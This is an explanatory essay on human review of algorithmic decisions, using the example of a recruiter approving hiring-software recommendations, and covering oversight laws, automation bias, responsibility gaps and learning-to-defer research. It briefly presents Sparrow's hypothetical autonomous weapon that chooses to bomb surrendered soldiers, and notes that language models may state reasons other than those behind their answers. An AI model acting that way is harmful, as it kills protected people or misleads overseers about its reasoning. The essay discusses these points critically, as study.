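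These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring software and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, the trade body Leaseurope reports.

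California's rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, meaning that a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. To count as human involvement, according to conditions quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, weigh it along with other relevant information, and have the power to decide differently as a result. If a recruiter meets all three conditions, the rules do not apply.

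If she does not, then from 1 January 2027 her employer must notify applicants in advance and let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). But an employer whose recruiter merely clicks may not have to offer an opt-out or appeal, because that duty does not apply to a hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job and does so without unlawful discrimination.

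Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* is broader. The governor signed it in May 2026, replacing a 2024 law that the state never implemented. It covers any tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in an important decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The law firm ZwillGen points out that human review does not automatically exempt a decision. An employer that rejects an applicant must explain the tool's role within 30 days and, if the applicant asks, offer "meaningful human review", though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output".

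The state attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November. Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the rules presume a score or recommendation influenced the decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. Decisions that went against the software also count in the employer's favour. The employer cannot rebut the presumption if a manager hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

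The Colorado law applies from 1 January 2027, but the rules were not yet final in early December. Enforcement is on hold until two weeks after a judge rules in a challenge by the AI company xAI, according to Staney. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. It largely exempts hospitals, health insurers and federally regulated medical devices, so it would not cover most of the medical decisions that AI now influences.

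| Law | Question about the human | The recruiter's 1,000 decisions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Did she have real influence on the result? | Solely automated if her review was a token one | May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Could she understand, override and stop the software? | Possibly compliant, even if she never does | 2 December 2027 for hiring software |
| California | Did she analyse the output and other relevant information, with authority to decide? | Outside the rules if she did, inside them if she only clicked | 1 January 2027 |
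| Colorado | Did the output affect the outcome more than trivially? | Covered, unless the employer proves independent review | 1 January 2027, enforcement on hold |

Under the GDPR and in California, adding a person to a decision can exempt it from the rules, so an employer has a reason to add one as cheaply as possible. Colorado's presumption weakens that incentive because the employer must have evidence that the person did some work.

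### Why a 99 per cent approval rate proves little

Very different reviews can produce the same approval rate, so 990 approvals are not enough to conclude that the recruiter approves without scrutiny.

| | Wrong recommendations | Her 10 overrides | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful recruiter | 10 | All correct | 0 |
| Weaker software, inattentive recruiter | 100 | All correct | 90 |
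| Good software, poor recruiter | 10 | All mistaken | 20 |

The average time can be misleading too. If she spends 10 seconds on each of 950 applications that clearly lack a required licence, she has almost seven minutes for each of the other 50. But if each file takes at least three minutes to read and she never spends more than 30 seconds on one, she cannot have read any of them.

In August, Colorado's attorney general proposed two alternative tests of whether a software output had influenced a decision. One of them asked, among other things, whether the decision matched the output, according to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog. Used alone, that question would count against an employer whose software was accurate, since recruiters would have good reason to agree with it. The adopted rules instead count departures from the output in the employer's favour, so a company could benefit by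 telling its recruiters to reverse a few recommendations a week. Agreement or disagreement means little until somebody checks whether the recruiter or the software was right.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that better definitions will not make these rules work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to override the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human input.

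Green objects that adding a token human easily satisfies a restriction on solely automated decisions. Letting people override an algorithm helps only if they do it at the right moments, and studies show people following bad advice and rejecting good advice. Policies that ask for meaningful input usually rely on explanations, training or warnings about automation bias. Green found little evidence that these make people good at catching an algorithm's errors, so the rules assign people a task they generally cannot do.

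He also argues that the rules make matters worse by giving false reassurance. They make a flawed tool easier to adopt without making it safer, because the agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who will check each result. If the tool then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. A city that wanted screening software, for instance, might test its recruiters on several hundred old applications, with and without the software, and publish how many of the software's errors they caught.

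Research since 2022 supports much of Green's pessimism. The radiologists who saw an AI's predictions became no more accurate on average, and the health workers in Kano chose among an AI's suggestions little better than chance. But suppliers who could adjust a model's credit lines reduced late payments, so people can sometimes correct an algorithm, especially if they have information it lacks. The credit result weakens Green's general claim but not his proposal, since an agency whose staff can correct an algorithm could produce the evidence he asks for.

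Green wrote his proposal for governments, and a private employer has no electorate to approve its software. His test could also keep a bad human process in place while an agency gathers proof about a better one, unless the agency had to compare the two. The comparison matters because Li and colleagues estimated that both of their models were far better than recruiters at finding people the firm would hire.

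### What a human reviewer can still offer

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gave a famous example of what a formula can miss. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, because it wasn't designed to account for broken legs. But Meehl distrusted intuition, and he later wrote with Robyn Dawes and David Faust that clinicians who are free to make exceptions seem to find too many.

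Appeals are a better way to find real exceptions, because the person affected usually knows what makes their case unusual. In her 8 hours and 20 minutes, the recruiter could give 25 rejected applicants 20 minutes each. She would then have time to ask about a career gap that she can only notice in a 30-second check. Green's evidence concerns people who must check every output, so it applies less to appeals of this kind. But few people appeal, as the insurance figures showed, so an employer would also need to re-examine a random sample of the applicants who did not.

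Some arguments for human decisions do not depend on accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge should also be liable to judgment. A program cannot meet this condition because, unlike a judge or juror, it could never be a defendant. The argument is strongest for criminal trials. In hiring, some applicants may care more about consistency. Most applicants offered a choice in the Philippine experiment picked an AI interviewer, although a person still made the hiring decision. A recruiter who clicks "approve" after 30 seconds also gives an applicant little of the respect that the argument is meant to protect.

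A human reviewer also gives the applicant someone to hold to account, though whether that is fair depends on how much control the reviewer had.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can know what it will do and control it. If the machine changes its behaviour as it learns, neither can fully predict what it will do. Blaming them would be unjust, but the machine is not a fit target for blame either, so nobody is responsible.

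Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers could say that they had warned of the risk and that the weapon made its own choice. Its commander did not pick the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

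One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they could not foresee the particular harm. An employer that knows its software misjudges 1 per cent of applicants cannot say which ones, but by using the software it chooses to accept about 10 mistakes in every 1,000. Sparrow considered a version of this reply and thought it unfair to hold the commander responsible once a weapon really chooses its own targets. The reply is more convincing for screening software, because the employer can measure the error rate before using it, but less so when a system fails in a way nobody had reason to test for.

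Other philosophers doubt that the technology creates a responsibility gap by itself. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a gap would appear only if people set up institutions that allowed it. Daniel Tigard distinguished several forms of responsibility in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). A company may owe an explanation and a remedy, for example, even if nobody there deserves punishment.

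The law can also require compensation without finding anyone at fault. Under the EU's revised product liability directive, due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026, makers of defective software can be liable for injuries and damaged property even if they were not careless. The directive would not help a wrongly rejected job applicant, because it does not cover lost income on its own. Compensation also does not meet Sparrow's demand for a person who could fairly take the blame for a death.

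### Blame for the nearest person

People usually do blame someone after an accident, despite Matthias's fear that nobody would be to blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

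One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off. The surprised pilots then stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them little practice at flying by hand at that height, and it returned control to them just when the speed readings had failed. Elish observed that public accounts focused on the pilots.

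The recruiter is in a similar position. She did not choose the software, the number of applications or the time she has for each, yet her name is on every rejection. If one turns out to be discriminatory, her employer can blame her, because the law required a human decision and she was free to override the software.

Colorado's law limits this tactic between companies. In discrimination cases, it divides fault between a tool's developer and the business using it according to each one's share in the violation. It also voids contract terms that would shift the cost of one company's own discrimination onto the other, and does not allow the use of such a tool as a defence. These provisions do not protect an employee from her employer, whereas Utah's agreement with Doctronic shields the named prescriber who never dealt with the patient.

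### Control without approving each action

The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and it entered UN talks on autonomous weapons the next year (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). It still has no agreed definition. The United States has criticised the term as subjective, and its Directive 3000.09 refers to "appropriate" human judgment instead.

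Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person controls an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and that is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to systems of people and machines, with two conditions:

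- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** its actions can be traced back to at least one person in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Suppose the recruiter's employer does not want to penalise applicants for past illness. The software marks a man down for a year out of work, which he spent in cancer treatment, and the recruiter accepts its recommendation to reject him. Tracking has failed, even though a person approved the decision. It also failed at Minab, where the target database was out of date.

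Tracing may also fail if the recruiter doesn't know how the software scores people. The personnel director who bought the software could still meet the tracing condition if he studied its weaknesses and accepts that he must answer for them. If he relied on the vendor's brochure, and nobody at the vendor understood how employers would use the product, nobody meets the condition.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An automatic limit on a broker's trading could satisfy both with nobody watching, provided that it reflects the losses the firm can bear and that a risk manager who understands it is responsible for it. This makes the definition useful for systems that act faster than people can. However, it does not specify which reasons are relevant when a vendor, an employer and an applicant have different ones. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as more of a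 philosophy than a specific theory that people can act on.

### Evidence of real review

An auditor who wanted to know whether the recruiter really reviews applications could look at several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides and their outcomes | What she changed, and whether she or the software was right | Mistakes she accepted stay hidden unless someone also samples the approvals |
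| Time per case | The range of times, and which documents she opened | She may open a document without reading it |
| Planted errors | The share of deliberately wrong recommendations she catches | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Power to stop the system | Who can halt it, how quickly, and whether anyone has | Staff may have the right to stop it but be afraid to |

Planted errors come closest to measuring attention directly. Airport security software already adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Suppose the employer mixes 50 invented applications with wrong recommendations into the recruiter's work, and she catches 20, or 40 per cent. She also overrides 10 real recommendations, and a second check confirms that eight of those were wrong. If she catches real errors at the same rate, those eight are 40 per cent of about 20 errors, so about 12 got past her. The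 estimate is rough, because with only 50 planted errors her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 54 per cent. In medicine or war, someone would also have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient or a weapon.

Outcomes are harder to measure, because the employer never learns how well rejected applicants would have done in the job. It could interview a small random group of them without telling the interviewers what the software had recommended. If many did well in the interviews, the recruiter's approvals were less reliable than they seemed.

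The power to stop a system needs testing too, since staff may hesitate to use it, as Knight Capital's technicians did. An employer can run a drill in which the recruiter suspects a fault and suspends the software, and time how long automatic rejections keep going out. An auditor should then ask how suspending it would affect her on an ordinary day. If she still has to clear 1,000 applications by evening, she is unlikely to switch the software off at noon. Colorado's August draft required companies to shield the people who review contested decisions from managerial pressure, according to Byte Back.

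## How to choose which decisions to hand over

A recruiter who must clear 1,000 applications by evening can examine only 50 of them properly, so her employer has to choose which 50. Hospitals with too few radiologists and banks with too few loan officers have the same problem.

A simple rule covers much of it. Let *s* be the chance that the system alone gets a case wrong, and *r* the chance that the decision is still wrong after a person has reviewed it. If an error costs *L* and a review costs *c*, a person should review the case when

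(*s* − *r*) × *L* > *c*.

If an error costs $10,000 and a review costs $50, the review has to cut the error rate by more than half a percentage point to save money.

| | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| System's error rate | 0.3% | 12% |
| Error rate after review | 0.1% | 8% |
| Expected saving from review | $20 | $400 |
| Cost of review | $50 | $50 |
| Send it to a person? | No | Yes |

Even a perfect reviewer would save only $30 on the easy case, which is less than the $50 her review costs. On the hard case, she is wrong 8 per cent of the time and the system is wrong 12 per cent of the time, so her review saves more than it costs. If she were also wrong 12 per cent of the time, there would be no reason to send her the case, however hard it was.

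To decide which cases to give an algorithm, an organisation needs estimates of both the algorithm's and the expert's error on each case. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argued for this case-by-case approach in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*. Researchers had mostly asked whether algorithms beat experts on average. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 cases are easy and 100 are hard. If nobody reviews the algorithm's decisions, errors cost $147,000 on average. If people review every case, errors and reviews together cost $139,000. If they review only the hard cases, the total falls to $112,000.

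The cost of a review changes with the workload. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies experts with limited capacity, whose queue grows with each new case. If a reviewer has time for only one more case today, and reviewing one of two waiting cases would save $400 and the other $100, the $100 case should not go to her, even though it would save more than the usual $50 cost of a review.

In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) point out that people who choose when to delegate can't see every relevant factor, so they treat cases that look alike to them in the same way. A manager might have 100 similar-looking files, 95 easy and five hard. Reviewing them all would cost $5,000 and save about $3,900, so she hands them all over, including the five hard ones, which were each worth reviewing.

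### Training a system to pass cases on

Computer scientists have long built systems that decline to answer when their confidence is low. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) points out that this approach ignores whether the person who receives a difficult case will do any better. It proposes "learning to defer", which trains a system to hand over cases based on both its own confidence and how well the person is likely to do.

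The two methods' training objectives differ only in the penalty for passing a case to a person. Both penalize the system for its own errors when it answers. The older method uses a fixed penalty for passing a case on, while learning to defer bases the penalty on the error the person then makes. Madras and colleagues show that the older method is the special case of learning to defer in which the person does equally well on every case.

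One example is a system that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. The older method would send all such cases to a doctor because the system's confidence in them is low. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising these melanomas, the system should decide the cases itself. Similarly, if the doctor is biased against a group of patients, a less biased system should send her fewer of that group's cases.

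Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe a common way to train such a system. The system can choose a diagnosis or "defer". In each training case, it is rewarded for choosing the true diagnosis and, if the expert was right, also for choosing "defer". The ideal system then passes a case on whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as its own best answer. If it is 70 per cent sure of pneumonia and the radiologist is right about 80 per cent of such images, she should decide. This is the review rule when review is free. If a review cost $50 and an error cost $10,000, her chance of being right would have to be more than half a percentage point higher than the system's.

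Researchers report large savings in experts' work. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a measure of the system's uncertainty to learning to defer. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs, their version sent 36 per cent of patients to experts, compared with 69 per cent for the ordinary method, and scored the same on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI at spotting early damage. Dividing the cases between them cut the number that needed a radiologist by 74 to 92 per cent.

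These figures come from data sets, and much of this research also simulates the human. Madras and colleagues, for instance, tested their method on three kinds of artificial decision maker. Simulated experts don't slow down, lose interest or change their minds after seeing the system's answer, as real ones might.

### Fact-checkers and a confident AI

Two of the economists behind the chest X-ray experiment have since tested selective delegation. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and earned more for correct answers.

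When the AI put the probability between 33 and 69 per cent, participants did better than the AI. At 50 per cent, where the AI was no better than a coin toss, they were right 62 per cent of the time. Outside that range, they would have done better to copy it. The economists therefore predicted that it would be best to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the rest to people. They tested this in a second experiment with new participants.

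| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

The prediction was correct. Dividing the cases also took an average of 20 seconds of human time per statement, compared with 45 when people judged every statement with the AI's help. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases added almost nothing. People did badly on the confident cases mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true.

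The advantage over full automation was only 1.6 percentage points, and it may not last. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. That estimate involved no new participants, and the people in the experiment were not experts. The advantage might stay larger if decisions went to someone like a loan officer who has spoken to the borrower.

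### What breaks the rule

The rule needs accurate numbers, and the system itself usually supplies the first. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) explains that if the system gives an expert a 70 per cent chance of being right, she should be right in about 70 of 100 such cases. The system's estimates of its own accuracy should meet the same standard. If it puts its chance of error at 0.3 per cent when the true figure is 12 per cent, the case never reaches a person. The mistake can go unnoticed for a long time if the system gets feedback only on the cases it passes on, as in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*. To find such mistakes, an organisation has to send reviewers a random sample of the cases the rule would have kept from them.

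Reviewers' error rates change too, even within a morning. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops. They correctly cleared 83 per cent of healthy women early in the morning but only 72 per cent by late morning. If a reviewer's error rate on the hard cases rose from 8 per cent at nine o'clock to 13 per cent at noon, her reviews would start to add errors. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks an expert's recent record and sends her fewer cases when it gets worse. It outperformed ordinary learning to defer, though the experts were simulated.

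Reviewers may also follow the system's answer. If a reviewer would be wrong 8 per cent of the time alone but mostly accepts the system's answers, her error rate will be closer to the system's 12 per cent. The organisation therefore has to measure reviewers' error rates under working conditions.

If a person has to decide every case, a similar calculation can determine when she should see advice. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, account for the time an expert spends on advice that contradicts her and the chance that she accepts it. Suppose accepting the advice would save $400 on average, and considering it costs $50 of her time. If she accepts such advice 30 per cent of the time, showing it is worth $120, so the system should show it. If she accepts it 10 per cent of the time, showing it is worth $40, which is less than the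 cost of her time, so the system should withhold it. The researchers tested their method on simulated people.

Rare disasters are harder to deal with because an average cost can hide them. Suppose that one error in 100 on the easy cases costs $10 million instead of $10,000. The average error then costs about $110,000, and a review that cuts the error rate from 0.3 to 0.1 per cent saves $220 per case instead of $20. The easy cases are now worth reviewing. But such a disaster happens only once in about 33,000 cases, so an organisation that has handled 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance of never having seen one. If it hasn't, it would wrongly conclude from its own records that it should stop reviewing the easy cases.

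Finally, a system and its reviewer may make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI gets 12 per cent of hard cases wrong, and a second AI, which caught 90 per cent of errors in tests, checks its work. The organisation would expect the error rate to fall to 1.2 per cent. But if a third of the errors come from gaps in training data that both systems share, and the second AI misses all of those while catching 90 per cent of the rest, the rate falls only to 4.8 per cent.

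### What the rule leaves out

If an employer can reverse a wrong rejection within a week for $200, a $50 review beforehand has to cut the error rate by at least 25 percentage points to pay for itself, so correcting mistakes afterwards makes more sense. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends stricter controls on actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or sending an email outside the company, than on reversible ones, such as drafting the email. The rule can account for reversibility through *L*, but only if someone has checked that the correction works in practice, since a rejected applicant may have taken another job by the time the employer calls back.

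People can also disagree about *L*. If a wrong rejection costs the applicant $9,000 and the employer $1,000, reviewing a hard case saves $400 in total but only $40 for the employer, which pays the $50 for the review. An employer that counts only its own costs will skip the review. Even people who agree on the dollar amounts might disagree about whether rejecting a good applicant is worse than hiring a bad one, and data on error rates can't settle that.

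Under the rule, a hearing also counts only for the errors it prevents. An applicant whose decision is given a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong would get no hearing, although European law may entitle her to give her side. Susienka goes beyond legal rights in *Bearing the Moral Weight*. She argues that people in certain roles, such as judges and doctors, owe others a human decision, and that handing it to AI risks degrading the dignity of both sides, even if the AI always reaches the same conclusion as an expert. The argument is stronger for a prison sentence than for a parking permit, and most decisions made by software fall between the two.

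Finally, under this rule reviewers see only hard cases, so they lose the routine practice that the Polish colonoscopy study suggests doctors may need. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that the AI could have done. In the example with 900 easy cases, sending a random 2 per cent of them to reviewers would cost $900. The same reviews would also help the organisation find cases in which the system was confident but wrong.

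### Will judgment stay human?

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expect better tools to make human judgment more valuable in most cases. In their 2025 model, a tool at first narrows the gap between workers because it replaces skilled implementation. As the tool improves, the gap may widen again because people with good judgment gain more from it. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that studies showing AI reducing inequality within firms may cover only the first stage.

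Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reply directly to these models, which leave judgment to people. They argue that AI agents that plan, act and learn will take over much of that judgment, and that the scarce resource will then be people's capacity to check the agents' work. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking depends on human time and experience. The paper sorts work by these two costs.

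| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues note that early AI products did well where a person could check the output in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. Checking an agent's week of work on a merger may take $2,000 of a lawyer's time. If an error costs $10,000, the check must cut the error rate by at least 20 percentage points to be worth its cost, so many firms will skip it. They expect unchecked work to spread because the firm keeps the gains while others bear part of the risk. They also expect a shortage of checkers, because juniors who no longer do routine work don't become experts, and today's experts turn their knowledge into the data that trains their replacements.

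The paper is theoretical, and its weakest assumption is that checking AI's work will continue to take a lot of effort. A computer can completely check a formal mathematical proof found by AI, and software tests catch many bugs with little effort. Catalini and colleagues answer that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots, which is a good answer for legal opinions but not for formal proofs.

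The two groups also disagree less than they seem to. A lawyer who checks the merger has to know what the client wanted and which risks matter, which is judgment in the sense used since the first section. Both groups leave people to decide what counts as a good result, but they disagree about who will make the many smaller choices along the way. The fact-checking experiment can't settle that disagreement, because each statement was either true or false, and a system can learn to predict which without weighing anything.

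The philosopher Scott Robbins objects to delegating some decisions at all. Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, distinguishes descriptions from evaluations. A camera system may report that a man is alone and loitering, but a person should decide whether he is "suspicious", because that word also says something about how people ought to behave. Robbins's later article, *What machines shouldn’t do* (2025), gives four reasons for keeping evaluations human:

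- Nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates.
- Machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires.
- They should not be in a position to change our values.
- Current AI cannot give the considerations that would justify its verdict.

Description and evaluation are hard to separate in practice. "Loitering" suggests that the man has no good reason to be there, and a system that reported "waiting for a bus" would lead to a different verdict. Even a factual-sounding term like a lender's "default" depends on somebody's decision about whether a payment two weeks late counts as one. Applied strictly, Robbins's principle would also rule out the single recommendation in the chest-pain example, because that recommendation includes a view about which harm is worse.

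More capable AI could prove some of these claims wrong but not others. The claim that better tools raise the value of judgment would fail if AI became better than people at spotting opportunities and choosing actions, and pay for those skills fell. Catalini and colleagues' claim would fail if checking became as cheap and reliable as the work itself. Better agents alone would strengthen it, because they would produce more work to check. Robbins's fourth reason may already be weakening, since language models readily give reasons for their answers, though these may not be the reasons that produced the answers.

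His first reason is different because testing evaluations requires an answer key, and people who disagree about values will not accept the same one. A higher score also cannot show that a machine is a moral agent, that it is acceptable for it to change people's values, or that a defendant is owed nothing more than a correct sentence. Those are moral and political claims, and rejecting them requires a moral or political argument.

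### Proposals for adjusting authority

Several researchers want to replace the fixed choice between human and machine with authority that changes as evidence comes in. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, gives an AI's recommendation a weight between 0 and 1, with the rest going to a method the organisation has already validated. Suppose the AI recommends putting 80 per cent of a fund in shares and the older method recommends 40. With a weight of 0.25 on the AI, the fund puts 50 per cent in shares. The weight rises or falls with evidence of the AI's reliability and the risk involved, but depends little on how confident the AI says it is.

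Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones on synthetic data. It scored best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler policy that moved quickly back to the validated method did better. The scoring favoured Dixon's policy because it measured the same objective the policy is designed to maximise. He also tested the policy on historical market data, where its investment results were competitive. The method suits decisions that an organisation can split, such as how much to invest, but not all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to hire an applicant or carry out a military strike.

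Google DeepMind's proposal covers a wider range of tasks, including those that AI agents delegate to other agents or to people. Tomašev and colleagues would set an agent's freedom according to features of the task, such as how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result and how subjective success is. If nobody can check a task's result precisely, the system should split the task into parts small enough to check. The system could skip this procedure for short, low-stakes and predictable tasks, because the overhead would outweigh the benefit.

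People would get more demanding review requests when uncertainty was high and fewer requests otherwise, because people who get constant alarms learn to click "approve" automatically. In a long chain of agents, each agent would have to stop at certain points and ask the human for new authority, or else accept full liability for what happened further down the chain.

Splitting a task into checkable parts works better for software than for decisions about people. An agent could correctly verify an applicant's degree, licence and dates of employment without showing whether she would be good at the job. Someone still has to weigh the parts against each other, and that step is hard to check for the reasons Robbins gives. The proposal also depends on the agents, or the people who run them, recognising when a task is uncertain, which is already a problem for learning to defer.

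| Proposal | What decides who acts | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Fixed cut-offs on the AI's confidence | Online participants checking facts |
| Mou and colleagues | The expert's recent record | Simulated experts |
| Dixon | A weight that follows the evidence | Synthetic data and past market data |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Features of the task, reassessed as it proceeds | A design, not a trial |

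None of the three adaptive proposals in the table has been tested in a trial where experts made real decisions. The best evidence from practice is for simpler arrangements. In MASAI, a fixed cut-off on a risk score determined which mammograms got a second reader, and this worked with real patients. Utah's prescription trial is closer to adjustable authority because it reduces doctors' review in stages, but after seven months it was still in its first stage.
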